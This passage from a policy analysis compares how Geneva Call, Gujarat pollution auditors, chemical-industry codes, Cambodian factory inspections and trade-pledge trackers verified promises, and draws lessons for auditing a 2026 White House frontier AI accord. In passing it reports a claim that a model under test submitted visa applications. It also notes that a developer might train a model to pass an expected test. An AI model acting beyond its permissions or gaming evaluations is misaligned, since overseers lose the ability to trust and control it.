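- Geneva Call sends its own missions, either as routine visits or after an allegation.

One such allegation concerned the Moro Islamic Liberation Front, a rebel group in the southern Philippines that had signed the landmine Deed. The Philippine armed forces accused it of laying mines during fighting in 2008 and 2009, and Geneva Call sent a mission in November 2009 to investigate. The mission found signs that somebody had used mines but could not establish that the Front was responsible. Months had passed since the incidents, and several armed forces had operated in the same areas.

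An inconclusive inquiry is still useful, because the accused group had to answer to someone it had made a promise to, and an outsider weighed its enemy's accusation. In the one-developer model, such an inquiry lowers f, the chance of wrongly condemning someone who kept a promise. It does little to raise p, the chance of catching someone who broke one, if the investigators can rarely determine who laid the mine.

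The destruction of stockpiles is easier to verify. The Polisario Front, which seeks independence for Western Sahara, signed in 2005 and destroyed about 20,000 mines over the following years, with outsiders watching. This is much stronger evidence than a declaration, because the group gave up weapons it could have used. But when it signed, the Front had been observing a ceasefire since 1991. The mines were therefore worth less to it than to a group at war, and its conduct is weak evidence of how such a group would behave.

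Independent researchers have worried about this. Gleditsch, Hug, Schubiger and Wucherpfennig, in *International Conventions and Nonstate Actors* (2018), treated signing the landmine Deed as a strategic choice and examined it together with governments' decisions about the landmine treaty. As von Stein did for the IMF's rules, they stressed selection effects, meaning that the groups that sign differ from those that don't. Jo's *Compliant Rebels* (2015) offers a reason for the difference. She found that rebels who want legitimacy at home and abroad are more likely to respect the laws of war. These rebels also have the most to gain from a signing ceremony in Geneva.

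The Deeds can still be useful. A group may sign because it already wants to stop using mines, and then use the Deed to hold its own commanders to that decision.

### A named recipient, and somewhere to complain

Supporters of countersigning can point to several advantages in these records. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, considers the accord "in many ways a positive step" (Londono 2026, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*). The first advantage is that a promise made to another party is harder to reinterpret later. When OpenAI said that the wording of its Preparedness Framework was ambiguous, it was interpreting a document it had written and could rewrite alone. If a signatory of the accord decided that its internal safety team counted as an "external auditor", the White House could reply that it had never agreed to that reading.

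A recipient can also ask for more. Geneva Call uses its relationship with a group to arrange visits and training and propose further Deeds. The White House did something similar on a smaller scale when it obtained the December deadlines.

A recipient also gives people somewhere to take a complaint. In early October Trump named four officials to lead the Super Intelligence Force. A State Department spokesman said that a model Anthropic was testing had submitted visa applications, and the incident soon prompted the task force's first "action" (Gold 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). By 16 October the task force was telling AI developers to report incidents and warning that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility" (Stan 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

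If the developers comply, these reports will make outsiders more likely to learn of a breach, which a countersignature alone can't do. But the task force has no statutory authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). Like the merchants' judge in the model by Milgrom and colleagues, it has to rely on others to punish a breach.

### Borrowed prestige and the countersigner's own interests

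Critics worry that a countersignature makes a promise look stronger than it is. Trump told reporters that the biggest people in the world had signed, "and I signed it as president", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*. A president's signature suggests that somebody powerful will make sure the companies comply, but Trump seemed to doubt that anyone could. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* quotes him as saying, "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models." Anyone who took the signature as proof of oversight would be falsely assured, at least until the auditors start reporting.

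A company can also write the promise it signs. Zuckerberg came up with the idea for the accord after talking with House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner, according to *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026). He discussed principles with Huang and circulated a draft before the lunch. Two people told Politico that Huang and administration officials had also helped shape the text. AI companies can usefully help with drafting because the people who run them know which controls are feasible, but a company that drafts its own promise is unlikely to include anything it would find painful to do. Geneva Call, by contrast, writes the Deeds and asks the armed groups to accept them.

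The White House also has goals for AI companies that are unrelated to keeping promises. On the day of the signing, five weeks before the midterm elections, Trump celebrated the industry's investment, said he would "never stifle the growth" of the technology, and described AI as a race with China that has no second place. A government with these goals would find it awkward to announce that a leading American company had broken its word. It might prefer to settle the matter quietly, or to accept a generous reading of what the company had promised.

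The government's technical experts may not be well placed to resist such pressure. In November the Associated Press reported that the White House had asked officials at the Commerce Department's AI standards centre, which is supposed to be independent, to report informally to a White House office (PBS News' *AP sources*, 2026). Closer ties could give the task force better technical advice, but they also make it harder for a rival company or a foreign government to treat the centre's view of a breach as impartial.

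Geneva Call has interests too. It needs signatories to show its donors, and it loses access if it denounces a group too readily. But it doesn't profit if the rebels win, and the Canton of Geneva is not a party to the fighting. The Canton will also still hold the Deeds after the next election, whereas the administration that received the 2023 commitments left office after eighteen months. An AI accord could easily gain similar continuity by naming a second recipient outside the White House, such as a court-like body, a university or a group of governments. Eight days before the signing, more than twenty countries, including Germany and Canada, had called for mandatory testing and independent reviews of the most advanced models, but the United States and Britain did not join them.

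If one of the six companies still has no external auditor in January, the White House task force can name it, give it more time or say nothing. Naming it would show the other five that missing a deadline has consequences.

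## Field evidence on auditors and industry codes

The White House accord leaves each company to appoint its own outside auditor. Companies in many other industries already choose and pay their auditors, and economists have measured the effects. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports the best test, a randomised trial in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India.

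### How plants in Gujarat bought their audits

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered heavily polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant hired a certified audit firm, whose team spent about a day in each of three seasons measuring its air and water pollution. The report went to the plant and to the state's pollution control board. Under the rules, a team could audit no more than 15 plants a year, a firm could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their certificates.

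Plants that kept the old system in the trial paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000. At the lower price, many auditors were probably skipping some measurements. The board thought the reports were useless and barely reviewed them. Industry then asked the High Court to abolish the audits, arguing that the board ignored them, but lost the case.

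The researchers and the board took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. They chose about half at random for a new system, which ran through 2009 and 2010 and made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
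3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings without warning, typically about ten days later.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also took repeat measurements at plants under the old system. The researchers could then compare the reports from both groups of auditors with the pollution the plants were releasing.

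| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| All pollutants: readings above the legal limit, according to auditors | 16% | 33% |
| All pollutants: readings above the limit, according to repeat measurements | 44% | 39% |
| Boiler dust: readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Boiler dust: readings just below the limit, according to repeat measurements | 19% | 14% |

(The first two rows follow from the paper's regression estimates. "Just below" means between 75% and 100% of the limit.)

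Under the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29% of all readings as within the limit. The new system cut that by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Very roughly, the chance of catching a breach (p in the one-developer model) rose from 0.35 to 0.86. The dust readings show that some false reporting continued.

In 2010, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these firms reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied, so the difference was not due to better auditors.

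The trial supports the view that companies should not pay their own auditors, though less conclusively than people often suggest, because the researchers tested the four changes as a package and could not separate their effects. They argue that the changes depend on each other. Without repeat measurements, an auditor could take the higher fee and still misreport, and an auditor whom the plant can replace still gains from a reputation for leniency. Reported pollution under the new system jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonus began, which is some separate evidence for the bonus. This evidence is weaker than the rest because the timing of the bonus was not random.

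### Cleaner plants, but few more within the limit

About six months after the last audits, a survey found that average pollution at plants under the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. Most of the reduction was in water pollution. But the share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

The two results are compatible because the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the board, made nearly all the cuts in pollution. When the board's own inspectors found a reading more than ten times the limit, the board issued a closure warning or cut off the plant's utilities in over 70% of cases. For readings less than 1.5 times the limit, it did so in under 10%. Honest audits raised p for every plant that broke the rules, but L, the loss from exposure, was large only for the worst offenders,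 so a plant slightly over the limit could keep polluting as before even after an accurate report.

The reform reduced the pollution people were exposed to, but a tracker who only counted compliant plants would have concluded that it had failed. The size of the reduction is less certain than its direction. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the reduction, and capping the top 1% of readings shrinks the estimate to 0.11, though Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine. They tentatively put the reform's cost at $1,300 per plant and its benefit at $7,300.

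### A voluntary code that nobody checked

The American chemical industry wrote its own safety and environmental code, Responsible Care, so the code is closer to the AI commitments than the Gujarat case, where plants were obeying a court order. In 1984 a leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. The industry's main US trade association launched the code in 1989 and made it a condition of membership.

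The code listed more than 100 management practices, but it didn't say how far a company had to cut its emissions. Each company set its own targets, assessed its own progress every year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". When King and Lenox examined the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), the association had expelled nobody for falling short.

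US law required both members and non-members to report their releases of toxic chemicals, which gave King and Lenox an advantage that nobody studying AI companies has. They followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business.

Larger firms, better-known firms and firms that polluted more than their peers were more likely to belong to the industry code. A heavily polluting company may value a respectable label more than a clean company does. Von Stein, by contrast, suspected that countries already inclined to comply with the IMF's rules were more likely to sign them.

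After 1990 members improved more slowly than non-members with similar size, visibility and starting emissions. Because members might have differed in ways the data didn't capture, King and Lenox also compared each firm with itself over time, which removes the effect of any permanent difference between firms. The estimate was still unfavourable to the code but no longer statistically significant, partly because this method relies only on the few firms that joined or left during the period. They were cautious about saying that the code did harm, but more confident that it had not helped. The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the same period, so a typical member could truthfully advertise large improvements that the code had not caused.

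Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt with selection differently. They looked for pressures that would push a company to join without directly affecting pollution at the plant they were studying. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an earlier version of the paper, give the example of Dow Chemical. Local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey might make the company more likely to join, and membership would then cover its plant in Louisiana too, but the pressure in New Jersey shouldn't clean up Louisiana by itself. (It might, if Dow copied cleaner technology from one plant to the other. The method assumes this doesn't happen much.)

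The later version of the study covered 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001 and found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the code. Pollution in the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase equals roughly four years of reductions. The earlier version, with a smaller sample, found an increase in only some of its calculations. The exact figure is therefore uncertain, but neither version found that membership made plants cleaner on average.

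The same two economists reached a much more favourable result on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents per 100 plants each year, a fall of 69.3%. When they matched members with similar non-members, the estimate fell to 0.66 accidents prevented per 100 plants. One plausible reason for the more favourable result is that a code can help a company do what is already in its interest, even if nobody checks. An explosion wrecks the company's own plant and gets into the news, while neighbours bear most of the harm from routine emissions.

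### When certification became compulsory

In 2002 the association announced that members would need independent certification. The scheme began in 2005, and every member had to complete audits of its headquarters and facilities by the end of 2007 and renew its certificate every three years after that. Researchers could therefore compare the same plants before and after outside audits began, using non-members to estimate what would have happened without them.

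Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared changes in emissions rather than levels at 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, which removes lasting differences between members and non-members. They also used instrumental variables, as in the Dow example, to account for who had joined. On average, certification had no statistically discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities either. These results don't rule out a small benefit, but they are disappointing for anyone who expects an audit alone to change a company's conduct.

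A likely explanation is that the certifiers checked management systems. According to a 2013 draft by Vidovic and colleagues, a company had to show that it had a system for setting and pursuing environmental goals, but the standard didn't require any particular level of emissions. An auditor could honestly certify a well-run system at a plant that polluted as much as before. The external audits in the White House accord have a similar weakness.

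The promises had also become less demanding relative to the law. According to the same draft, government rules covered 75% of the code's original activities by 2002, up from 13% in 1988. Certifying that members carried out those activities could add little to what regulators already required.

Andrew King, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, later described successful industry codes as having impartial evaluation, often by third parties, as well as pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation to discipline members. He and Lenox had earlier contrasted Responsible Care with the American nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. The institute twice passed its own assessment of a member to the government regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. Nuclear operators were also few and competed less than chemical companies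 do. There are even fewer frontier AI developers, but they compete fiercely.

Membership could also reduce official scrutiny. Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, found that Responsible Care members had fewer, and possibly more lenient, planned workplace-safety inspections than other firms. This may have been reasonable if the code did reduce accidents. But a government can make a mistake by relaxing its checks because a company has signed a code, as it would have for emissions.

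### Who finds violations, and which factories improve

Large retailers and clothing brands send auditors to their suppliers' factories to look for child labour, unpaid overtime, blocked fire exits and similar abuses. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, examined who the auditors were and what they reported. Their summary of the study, which covered nearly 17,000 audits of nearly 6,000 suppliers, lists several circumstances in which auditors reported fewer violations:

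- someone on the team had visited the factory before
- the team had less experience or training
- everyone on the team was a man
- the supplier had paid for the audit instead of the buyer

*Monitoring the Monitors* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2014), an earlier account of the research, adds that the useful training was in auditing. Auditors with more formal education did not find significantly more violations than their colleagues.

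This evidence is weaker than the Gujarat trial's because nobody rechecked the factories to count the actual violations. A returning auditor might report fewer violations because she has grown friendly with the manager, or because the manager fixed the problems she found last time. Suppliers that pay for their own audits might also be better run. Still, the finding about payment agrees with the Gujarat trial, and together they make a fairly strong case against letting a company choose and pay its own auditor.

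The same researchers studied when suppliers improve after auditors find violations in *Improving working conditions in global supply chains* (2020). An earlier version of that paper reports that suppliers improved more when they were at greater risk of public exposure and when their buyers were more sensitive to it. They also improved more when auditors were highly trained and when the monitoring programme signalled a cooperative approach, and they improved most when both were true.

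Training therefore seems to help with both jobs, but personal relationships may help with one and hurt the other. A factory manager is more likely to discuss a problem with an auditor she trusts, but that auditor may be less likely to write it down. This conflict will be greater for evaluators embedded in AI companies, who stay far longer than factory auditors do. Rotating them often would keep them independent, but each newcomer would have to learn the company's systems. Duflo and colleagues expected the same problem in financial auditing, and suggested assigning auditors for longer than a year where getting to know the client is expensive. An outside body could assign an AI evaluator to a company for a fixed term and then replace it, regardless of what the company thought of its reports.

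Independence and repeat measurements make a report more accurate, but whether that accuracy matters to the company depends on who reads the report. In Gujarat the reader was a board that could shut a plant down. In supply chains it is a buyer who may take its orders elsewhere. In Cambodia's garment industry it was, for a time, the US government, which tied export quotas to working conditions.

### From factories to AI developers

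Gujarat's auditors had an easier job than anyone auditing an AI developer. The legal limit for boiler dust was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and a second team with the same equipment could check the reading ten days later. A promise to mitigate a risk "sufficiently" gives an auditor no unit to measure in and no limit to check against. Even in Gujarat, plants knew the audit dates in advance and could run their filters that day, much as a developer that expects a certain test might train its model to pass it.

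The board's powers also matter. In the year before the trial, it had cut off utilities at about one plant in ten, and Duflo and colleagues expected plants to clean up only if honest reports would lead to penalties that cost more than the clean-up. No authority has a similar record of penalizing frontier AI developers. Without a comparable penalty, honest auditors might improve the developers' reports but leave their conduct unchanged.

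Part of the trial's design also depended on having hundreds of plants and dozens of audit firms, which let researchers assign auditors by lottery and average out the differences between plants. With six developers and a few qualified evaluators, a lottery would still stop a company from picking a lenient auditor, but researchers would learn little about whether auditing works. Having few auditors might help, since each has a more visible reputation to protect. Duflo and colleagues doubted that reputation is enough, because even very concentrated US audit markets had not kept reports reliable without regulatory oversight.

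Repeat measurements would transfer more easily, at least for tests that give a number. A second team, chosen by neither the developer nor the first evaluator, could rerun a random fifth of the tests on the same version of the model and publish how often the results agreed. The first evaluator would not know which tests would be repeated, so it would have a reason to do all of them properly. The developer would have to keep that version available and give both teams the same access.

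## Monitoring of trade agreements

Much like AI developers, each government that signs a trade agreement wants its partners to keep their promises while it makes an exception for itself. Four arrangements made since 1999 gave their monitors very different backing. One relied on customs officers who could hold up a factory's goods, while another relied on little more than a monthly chart from a think tank.

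### Inspectors in Cambodia's garment factories

In 1998 Cambodia exported almost half a billion dollars' worth of clothing. American textile firms wanted limits on these imports, and American labour groups complained that the factories abused their workers. The two governments addressed both concerns in a textile agreement that began in 1999. It set quotas on the twelve largest categories of Cambodian clothing, but the US agreed to raise them each year if the factories substantially complied with Cambodian labour law and international labour rights.

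The US raised the quotas by 9% for each of the years 2000, 2001 and 2002, then by 12% and 18%, according to Polaski (2005), in *Combining Global and Local Forces*. She valued the 2002 increase at $56.4 million. (Polaski was the State Department's special representative for labour affairs until 2002, so she was assessing a policy of her own former department.)

Cambodia's own inspectors could not produce credible reports. Civil servants earned about $28 a month, and inspectors commonly took bribes from employers. So the two governments turned to the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labour agency, which had never inspected private workplaces before. It trained eight local monitors, who checked each factory against a list of 156 items.

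At first, the quota increase went to the country as a whole and inspections were voluntary, so a factory could turn the monitors away, save the cost of better conditions and still share the reward. In 2001 the Cambodian government restricted export quotas to factories that took part in the monitoring. The ILO's first report on a group of factories gave only totals. After a second visit some months later, the ILO named each factory and listed what that factory had and had not fixed.

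By mid-2004 the ILO had reported on second visits to 121 factories. About 69% of them had carried out at least a third of its suggestions, but only 8% had carried out more than two-thirds. Factories were more willing to correct wages than to respect the right to form unions. Only 7 had done nothing about the wage problems the monitors found, while 30 had done nothing about problems with freedom of association.

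Some foreign buyers also used the reports. Nike left Cambodia after a BBC programme alleged child labour at one of its suppliers, and returned after the ILO's first report. Polaski took export figures as evidence that buyers were using the reports more widely. Exports of clothing outside the quotas grew by 302% between 1999 and 2002, compared with 45% for clothing under quota. This evidence is weaker than the Nike example, since exports without a quota would probably have grown faster anyway.

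### When the quotas and the naming stopped

The worldwide quota system expired at the end of 2004, which ended the reward for good conditions. The inspections, by then called Better Factories Cambodia, continued. *Lights On* (Robertson, 2019) reports average compliance of 79% in 2004, 84% in 2005 and 83% in 2006. These averages come from 19, 48 and 269 factories, so they are a poor guide to the effect of ending the quotas.

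Research that followed individual factories is more informative. *Pioneering a New Approach to Improving Working Conditions in Developing Countries* (Robertson, 2020) describes evidence that factories seldom reversed an improvement, even after the quotas ended. Many improvements cost more to make than to maintain, and some may have helped the business. Buyers could also still see which factories complied. The quotas may therefore have mattered most at the start, by leading factories to try changes they later had their own reasons to keep.

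Under pressure from the factories, the programme stopped naming them publicly in November 2006. It still inspected them, sent the results to factories and buyers, and published industry totals. In *Public Disclosure, Reputation Sensitivity, and Labor Law Compliance*, Ang, Brown and colleagues used 1,154 inspections to compare compliance before and after the change.

| Average compliance | While the programme named factories | After it stopped |
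|---|---|---|
| First visit | 82.5% | 88.3% |
| Second visit | 84.8% | 88.4% |
| Third visit | 86.2% | 89.2% |

Factories improved faster while the programme named them publicly. Average compliance rose by 2.3 percentage points between the first and second visits during that period, and by only 0.1 points afterwards. Factories appeared to behave better after the naming stopped, but Ang and colleagues think the most likely reason is that those joining later were better to begin with.

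To measure this more directly, they looked at when a factory first met each requirement. They estimated that naming made a factory about 25 percentage points more likely to meet a requirement for the first time. That figure is probably too high, because it includes requirements that a factory already met at its first visit, and most of the data from the naming period came from first visits. When they analyzed each visit separately, naming still had a large effect at the second visit but little or none at the third. Even the second-visit estimate is hard to reconcile with a rise of 2.3 points in the averages, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

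After November 2006, conditions worsened in factories whose main buyer had no public commitment to social responsibility, though they stayed better than at the start. Factories with reputation-sensitive buyers kept improving, but more slowly. Naming therefore seems to have mattered most where no buyer was already pressing for better conditions.

### When the naming resumed

In 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Later that year, Better Factories Cambodia announced that it would name factories again, and the first results went online in March 2014. It published factories' records on 21 critical issues, such as child labour, locked emergency exits and unpaid overtime, and listed the worst performers on a broader set of 52 issues.

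Some factories corrected violations before their names were published. Better Work's *Transparency in Cambodia's Garment Sector Working Conditions*, from the ILO's wider factory programme, describes a factory that monitors had assessed thirteen times in more than ten years. The factory corrected 38 of its 47 violations as disclosure approached. The programme counted 134 violations on the critical issues in April 2014 and 87 in June, and the share of factories holding regular evacuation drills rose from 55% to 73%. These early figures have no comparison group.

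Robertson compared the 21 critical issues with the other requirements that inspectors checked. After disclosure resumed, compliance on the critical issues rose by 2.6 percentage points relative to all other requirements, and by 4.5 points relative to those outside the list of 52. Meanwhile, average compliance across all requirements fell from 92.0% in 2014 to 88.6% in 2017. Factories may therefore have achieved some of the relative gain by moving effort from unpublished items to published ones. AI developers graded on a fixed list of indicators have the same incentive.

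The worst performers fell a further 3.6 points behind other factories, though part of that may result from the comparison itself, because factories were listed for scoring badly. Robertson found that many resembled factories that had closed, which were small and often Cambodian-owned, and suggested that they lacked money and customers. If so, they were like the states that, in the Chayeses' account, break treaties because they can't do what they promised, and publicity alone was unlikely to help the factories.

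All these figures describe what inspectors saw. According to Human Rights Watch's *Better Factories Cambodia*, workers told researchers that managers coached them before every kind of visit. The detailed reports went to managers and brands but not to workers, who could have corrected them. The programme also missed the smaller subcontractors that did some of the exporting factories' work.

### The G20's promise and two ways of counting

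In November 2008, as the financial crisis spread, leaders of the G20 group of large economies promised to raise no new barriers to trade or investment for twelve months. HuffPost reported an early count by the World Trade Organization (WTO) in which six members, including Brazil, India and Russia, had already broken the promise. In 2009 the leaders asked the WTO and other international bodies to monitor the pledge and report publicly. *WTO Trade Monitoring Ten Years on* (Pedersen, Diakantoni and colleagues, 2018) describes this mandate. The WTO shared the work with the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body.

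These monitors answered to the governments they monitored. In 2009, the economist Simon Evenett launched an independent rival, which *Global Trade Alert* (2009) describes.

By October 2014 the WTO had recorded 1,244 restrictive measures by G20 members since the crisis began. Governments had removed only 282 of them, according to the trade-law centre tralac, although they had also promised to roll back new barriers. Global Trade Alert's numbers were much larger. Its *What Restraint?*, which covered the first five years of the pledge, drew on nearly 3,800 reports of trade-related measures. VoxEU reported that the team documented another 2,001 in the months after the G20's September 2013 summit. The WTO and Global Trade Alert counted in different units, so comparing their totals would not show how many breaches the WTO missed.

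The gap arose partly because the official reports concentrated on import and export restrictions like those of the 1930s, and on measures such as anti-dumping duties, which target goods sold unusually cheaply. Global Trade Alert also counted state help that put foreign firms at a disadvantage.

The official monitors also did not revise earlier totals when new information appeared. Suppose a government introduces ten measures in a year, and outsiders discover six in time for the annual report and four later. The official figure stays at six, while a tracker that revises its records eventually reaches ten. An unrevised series therefore omits the measures that governments hid best. According to a critique from the Global Solutions Initiative, some G20 governments also failed to cooperate in verifying measures, and many notified the WTO late, especially about subsidies. The critique relied on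 Global Trade Alert's data, so it was hardly neutral.

The two trackers reached opposite conclusions. The WTO's 2014 report described governments' response to the crisis as much more muted than people had expected, while Global Trade Alert found the retreat into protectionism stronger than previously thought. Both could be right if people in 2008 had feared a repeat of the 1930s. Having two datasets at least allowed researchers to check the official account. IISD's *Did the protectionist dog bark?* compared the measures each had found.

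It is harder to establish whether publication restrained anyone. Global Trade Alert counted a surge in new measures in 2008 and 2009, a decline in 2010 and 2011 as growth prospects improved, and another acceleration when growth slowed. Monitoring continued throughout, so the changes matched governments' temptation to protect their industries better than they matched the risk of exposure. Monitoring may still have kept the overall number of measures down, but the WTO's binding rules were restraining the same governments at the same time, and nobody knows what those governments would have done without monitoring.

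Public exposure does not seem to have bothered the G20 leaders much. They repeated the pledge in September 2009 despite published evidence that they had broken it, as GlobalCapital's *Trade barriers raised despite G20 pledge, report shows* pointed out.

### China's missing purchases

The promise China made to the US in the "Phase One" trade agreement of early 2020 was unusually easy to check. China agreed to buy $200 billion more in American goods and services over 2020 and 2021 than it would have at 2017 levels, an implied total of $502.4 billion. In *US-China phase one tracker* (2020), Chad Bown of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, a Washington think tank, began comparing China's monthly purchases of goods with the annual targets. He used both Chinese import records and American export records, so neither government could easily have inflated the figures.

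Fortune (2020) reported Bown's October 2020 estimate that China had met only a third of that year's goal, and described his tracker as widely regarded as the most authoritative. By the end of 2021 China had bought $288.8 billion, or 57% of the promised total (The Wire China, 2022). It would have bought $13.6 billion more if it had repeated its 2017 purchases in both years.

China didn't keep its promise, even though anyone watching was almost certain to notice a shortfall. The US government could read its own customs data, so it probably learned little from Bown's tracker. His charts mainly made it difficult for either government to tell the public that the deal was working. Bown couldn't penalize China, and any response was up to Washington.

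China may also have been unable to comply. The pandemic and the recession that followed disrupted trade, and Bown thought the target had been "a bit too aspirational" from the beginning. In *China Bought None Of The Extra $200 Billion Of US Exports* (2022), he concluded that governments should not make deals that an unforeseen event will make impossible to fulfil. The case is therefore good evidence that accurate tracking can't make up for a badly designed promise, but weaker evidence about how China would have treated a realistic one.

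### A complaint about a single factory

The US–Mexico–Canada Agreement, which took effect in July 2020, has a "rapid response" procedure for factories in Mexico that deny workers the right to organise or bargain collectively. Anyone can petition the US government, which has 30 days to review the complaint. If it finds the complaint credible, it asks Mexico to investigate and correct any violation. A panel can hear disputed cases. A factory that does not comply can lose its tariff benefits under the agreement or face other penalties (USTR, *Chapter 31 Annex A; Facility-Specific Rapid-Response Labor Mechanism*).

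The US opened two cases in 2021, four in 2022, 12 in 2023, 13 in 2024 and six in 2025 up to August, according to Opportimes' *The United States increases surveillance of labor reform in Mexico* (2025). According to HR Policy Global, only two of the 31 cases under President Biden reached a panel, and most ended with the factory paying back wages, rehiring workers it had wrongly fired or allowing a fair union election.

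In June 2025, a union and the campaign group Rethink Trade complained that Transportista Kamu, a trucking company that serves Hyundai, had fired workers for union activity. Both governments agreed. The company reinstated the workers with back pay and later signed an agreement giving union organisers access to its staff, according to Rethink Trade (2026).

The offender would usually rather pay than lose its future trade, as in Milgrom and colleagues' model of the merchants' judge. But the mechanism costs far more to run than a website. Bown (2024) describes the considerable money and staff both governments devoted to it.

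Pressure on a factory can begin before anyone has established a violation. In October 2026 the US asked Mexico to investigate Carolina Performance Fabrics, which makes textiles for cars, and suspended the final assessment of duties on its goods. The goods could still enter the US, according to IANS's *US seeks Mexico probe into workers' rights* (2026), but the final duty on them was still uncertain.

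Such a measure could harm an innocent factory, and the accuser, the US, is not neutral. The U.S. Department of Labor presents the mechanism as a way of putting American workers and businesses first. An independent panel is a useful safeguard. The first such panel, which heard a case over the San Martín mine in Zacatecas, ruled against the US (Kagan, 2024, *Mexico prevails in first USMCA RRM panel decision*).

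Unions like the mechanism but want it to work better. In a September 2026 letter, published in *Steelworkers join Canadian and Mexican unions in calling for improved labour rights* (St. Pierre, 2026), unions from all three countries complained of flawed investigations and excessive delays by panels. Cases can be slow even without a panel. In February 2026 the two governments announced remedies at four workplaces, about six to fifteen months after the petitions arrived, based on the dates in Wallace (2026).

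The mechanism's wider effect is also uncertain. The American Economic Liberties Project, which houses Rethink Trade, counted 37 cases at 36 workplaces by June 2025, but Mexico has thousands of export factories. Benjamin Davis of the United Steelworkers told the group that the mechanism had probably influenced other employers by example but had not significantly changed conditions for the Mexican working class. Cases arise only where workers are organised or brave enough to complain.

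The threat of losing tariff benefits may now be weakening, because a factory has less reason to protect benefits that might disappear anyway. The US declined in the summer of 2026 to extend the USMCA, which triggered annual reviews (Neuffer, *USTR initiates next stage of USMCA review*, 2026). The agreement's labour procedure was still in force in October but was under negotiation (ICPA, *Labor*, 2026).

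### What stood behind each monitor

| Arrangement | Who monitored | What they published | What a breach cost | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–Cambodia textile agreement | ILO inspectors | Named factories' records until 2006 and from 2014, with only totals in between | Smaller quota increases until 2004, and possibly lost orders | Most factories improved, more slowly after naming stopped |
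| G20 pledge | WTO, OECD and UNCTAD, and separately Global Trade Alert | Lists and counts of trade measures | Embarrassment | 1,244 restrictive measures by October 2014 on the WTO's count, 282 of them removed |
| Phase One purchases | Chad Bown | Monthly purchases compared with targets | Whatever the US government chose to impose | China bought 57% of the promised total |
| US–Mexico–Canada labour mechanism | US and Mexican governments, after complaints | Cases and agreed remedies | Delayed customs decisions and possible loss of tariff benefits | 37 cases by mid-2025, with most of the first 31 ending in remedies at the factory |

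The table fits the theory's prediction that monitors succeed when somebody can punish a breach, but four cases can't prove it, because they differ in almost everything else. Rehiring a few drivers is much cheaper than buying another $200 billion of goods, and a factory that depends on American customers is easier to pressure than China is. The outcomes can't be compared either, because there is no common measure for meeting 57% of a purchase target and raising compliance with labour rules by 2.6 points.

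A single case can still disprove a general claim. Phase One shows that frequent, accurate and public tracking is not always enough to secure compliance. In Cambodia after 2014, compliance on the published issues improved relative to compliance on unpublished ones, long after the quotas had ended. This makes it hard to argue that publicity achieves nothing without quotas or fines. However, buyers could still take their orders elsewhere, so factories risked losing business as well as being embarrassed.

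The Cambodian changes are the best evidence of the four because the same programme inspected the same industry under different rules. But other events make the effect of those rules harder to isolate. The programme stopped naming factories less than two years after the quotas ended, and it resumed after Rana Plaza had made clothing brands everywhere more nervous about their suppliers. Robertson's comparison between issues accounts for the effect of Rana Plaza better than a before-and-after comparison, provided that the brands did not start to care more about the same 21 issues for their own reasons.

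Among these arrangements, the AI companies' joint commitments look most like the G20 pledge. Both have broad wording, powerful signatories and several trackers that count different things. Anyone tracking the AI commitments could easily adopt Global Trade Alert's practice of revising old totals as new evidence emerges, so that a breach discovered two years late still enters the company's record. The Cambodian experience also supports naming individual companies rather than publishing industry averages, because an average lets a careless developer benefit from the reputation of more careful ones.

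## Verification in arms control

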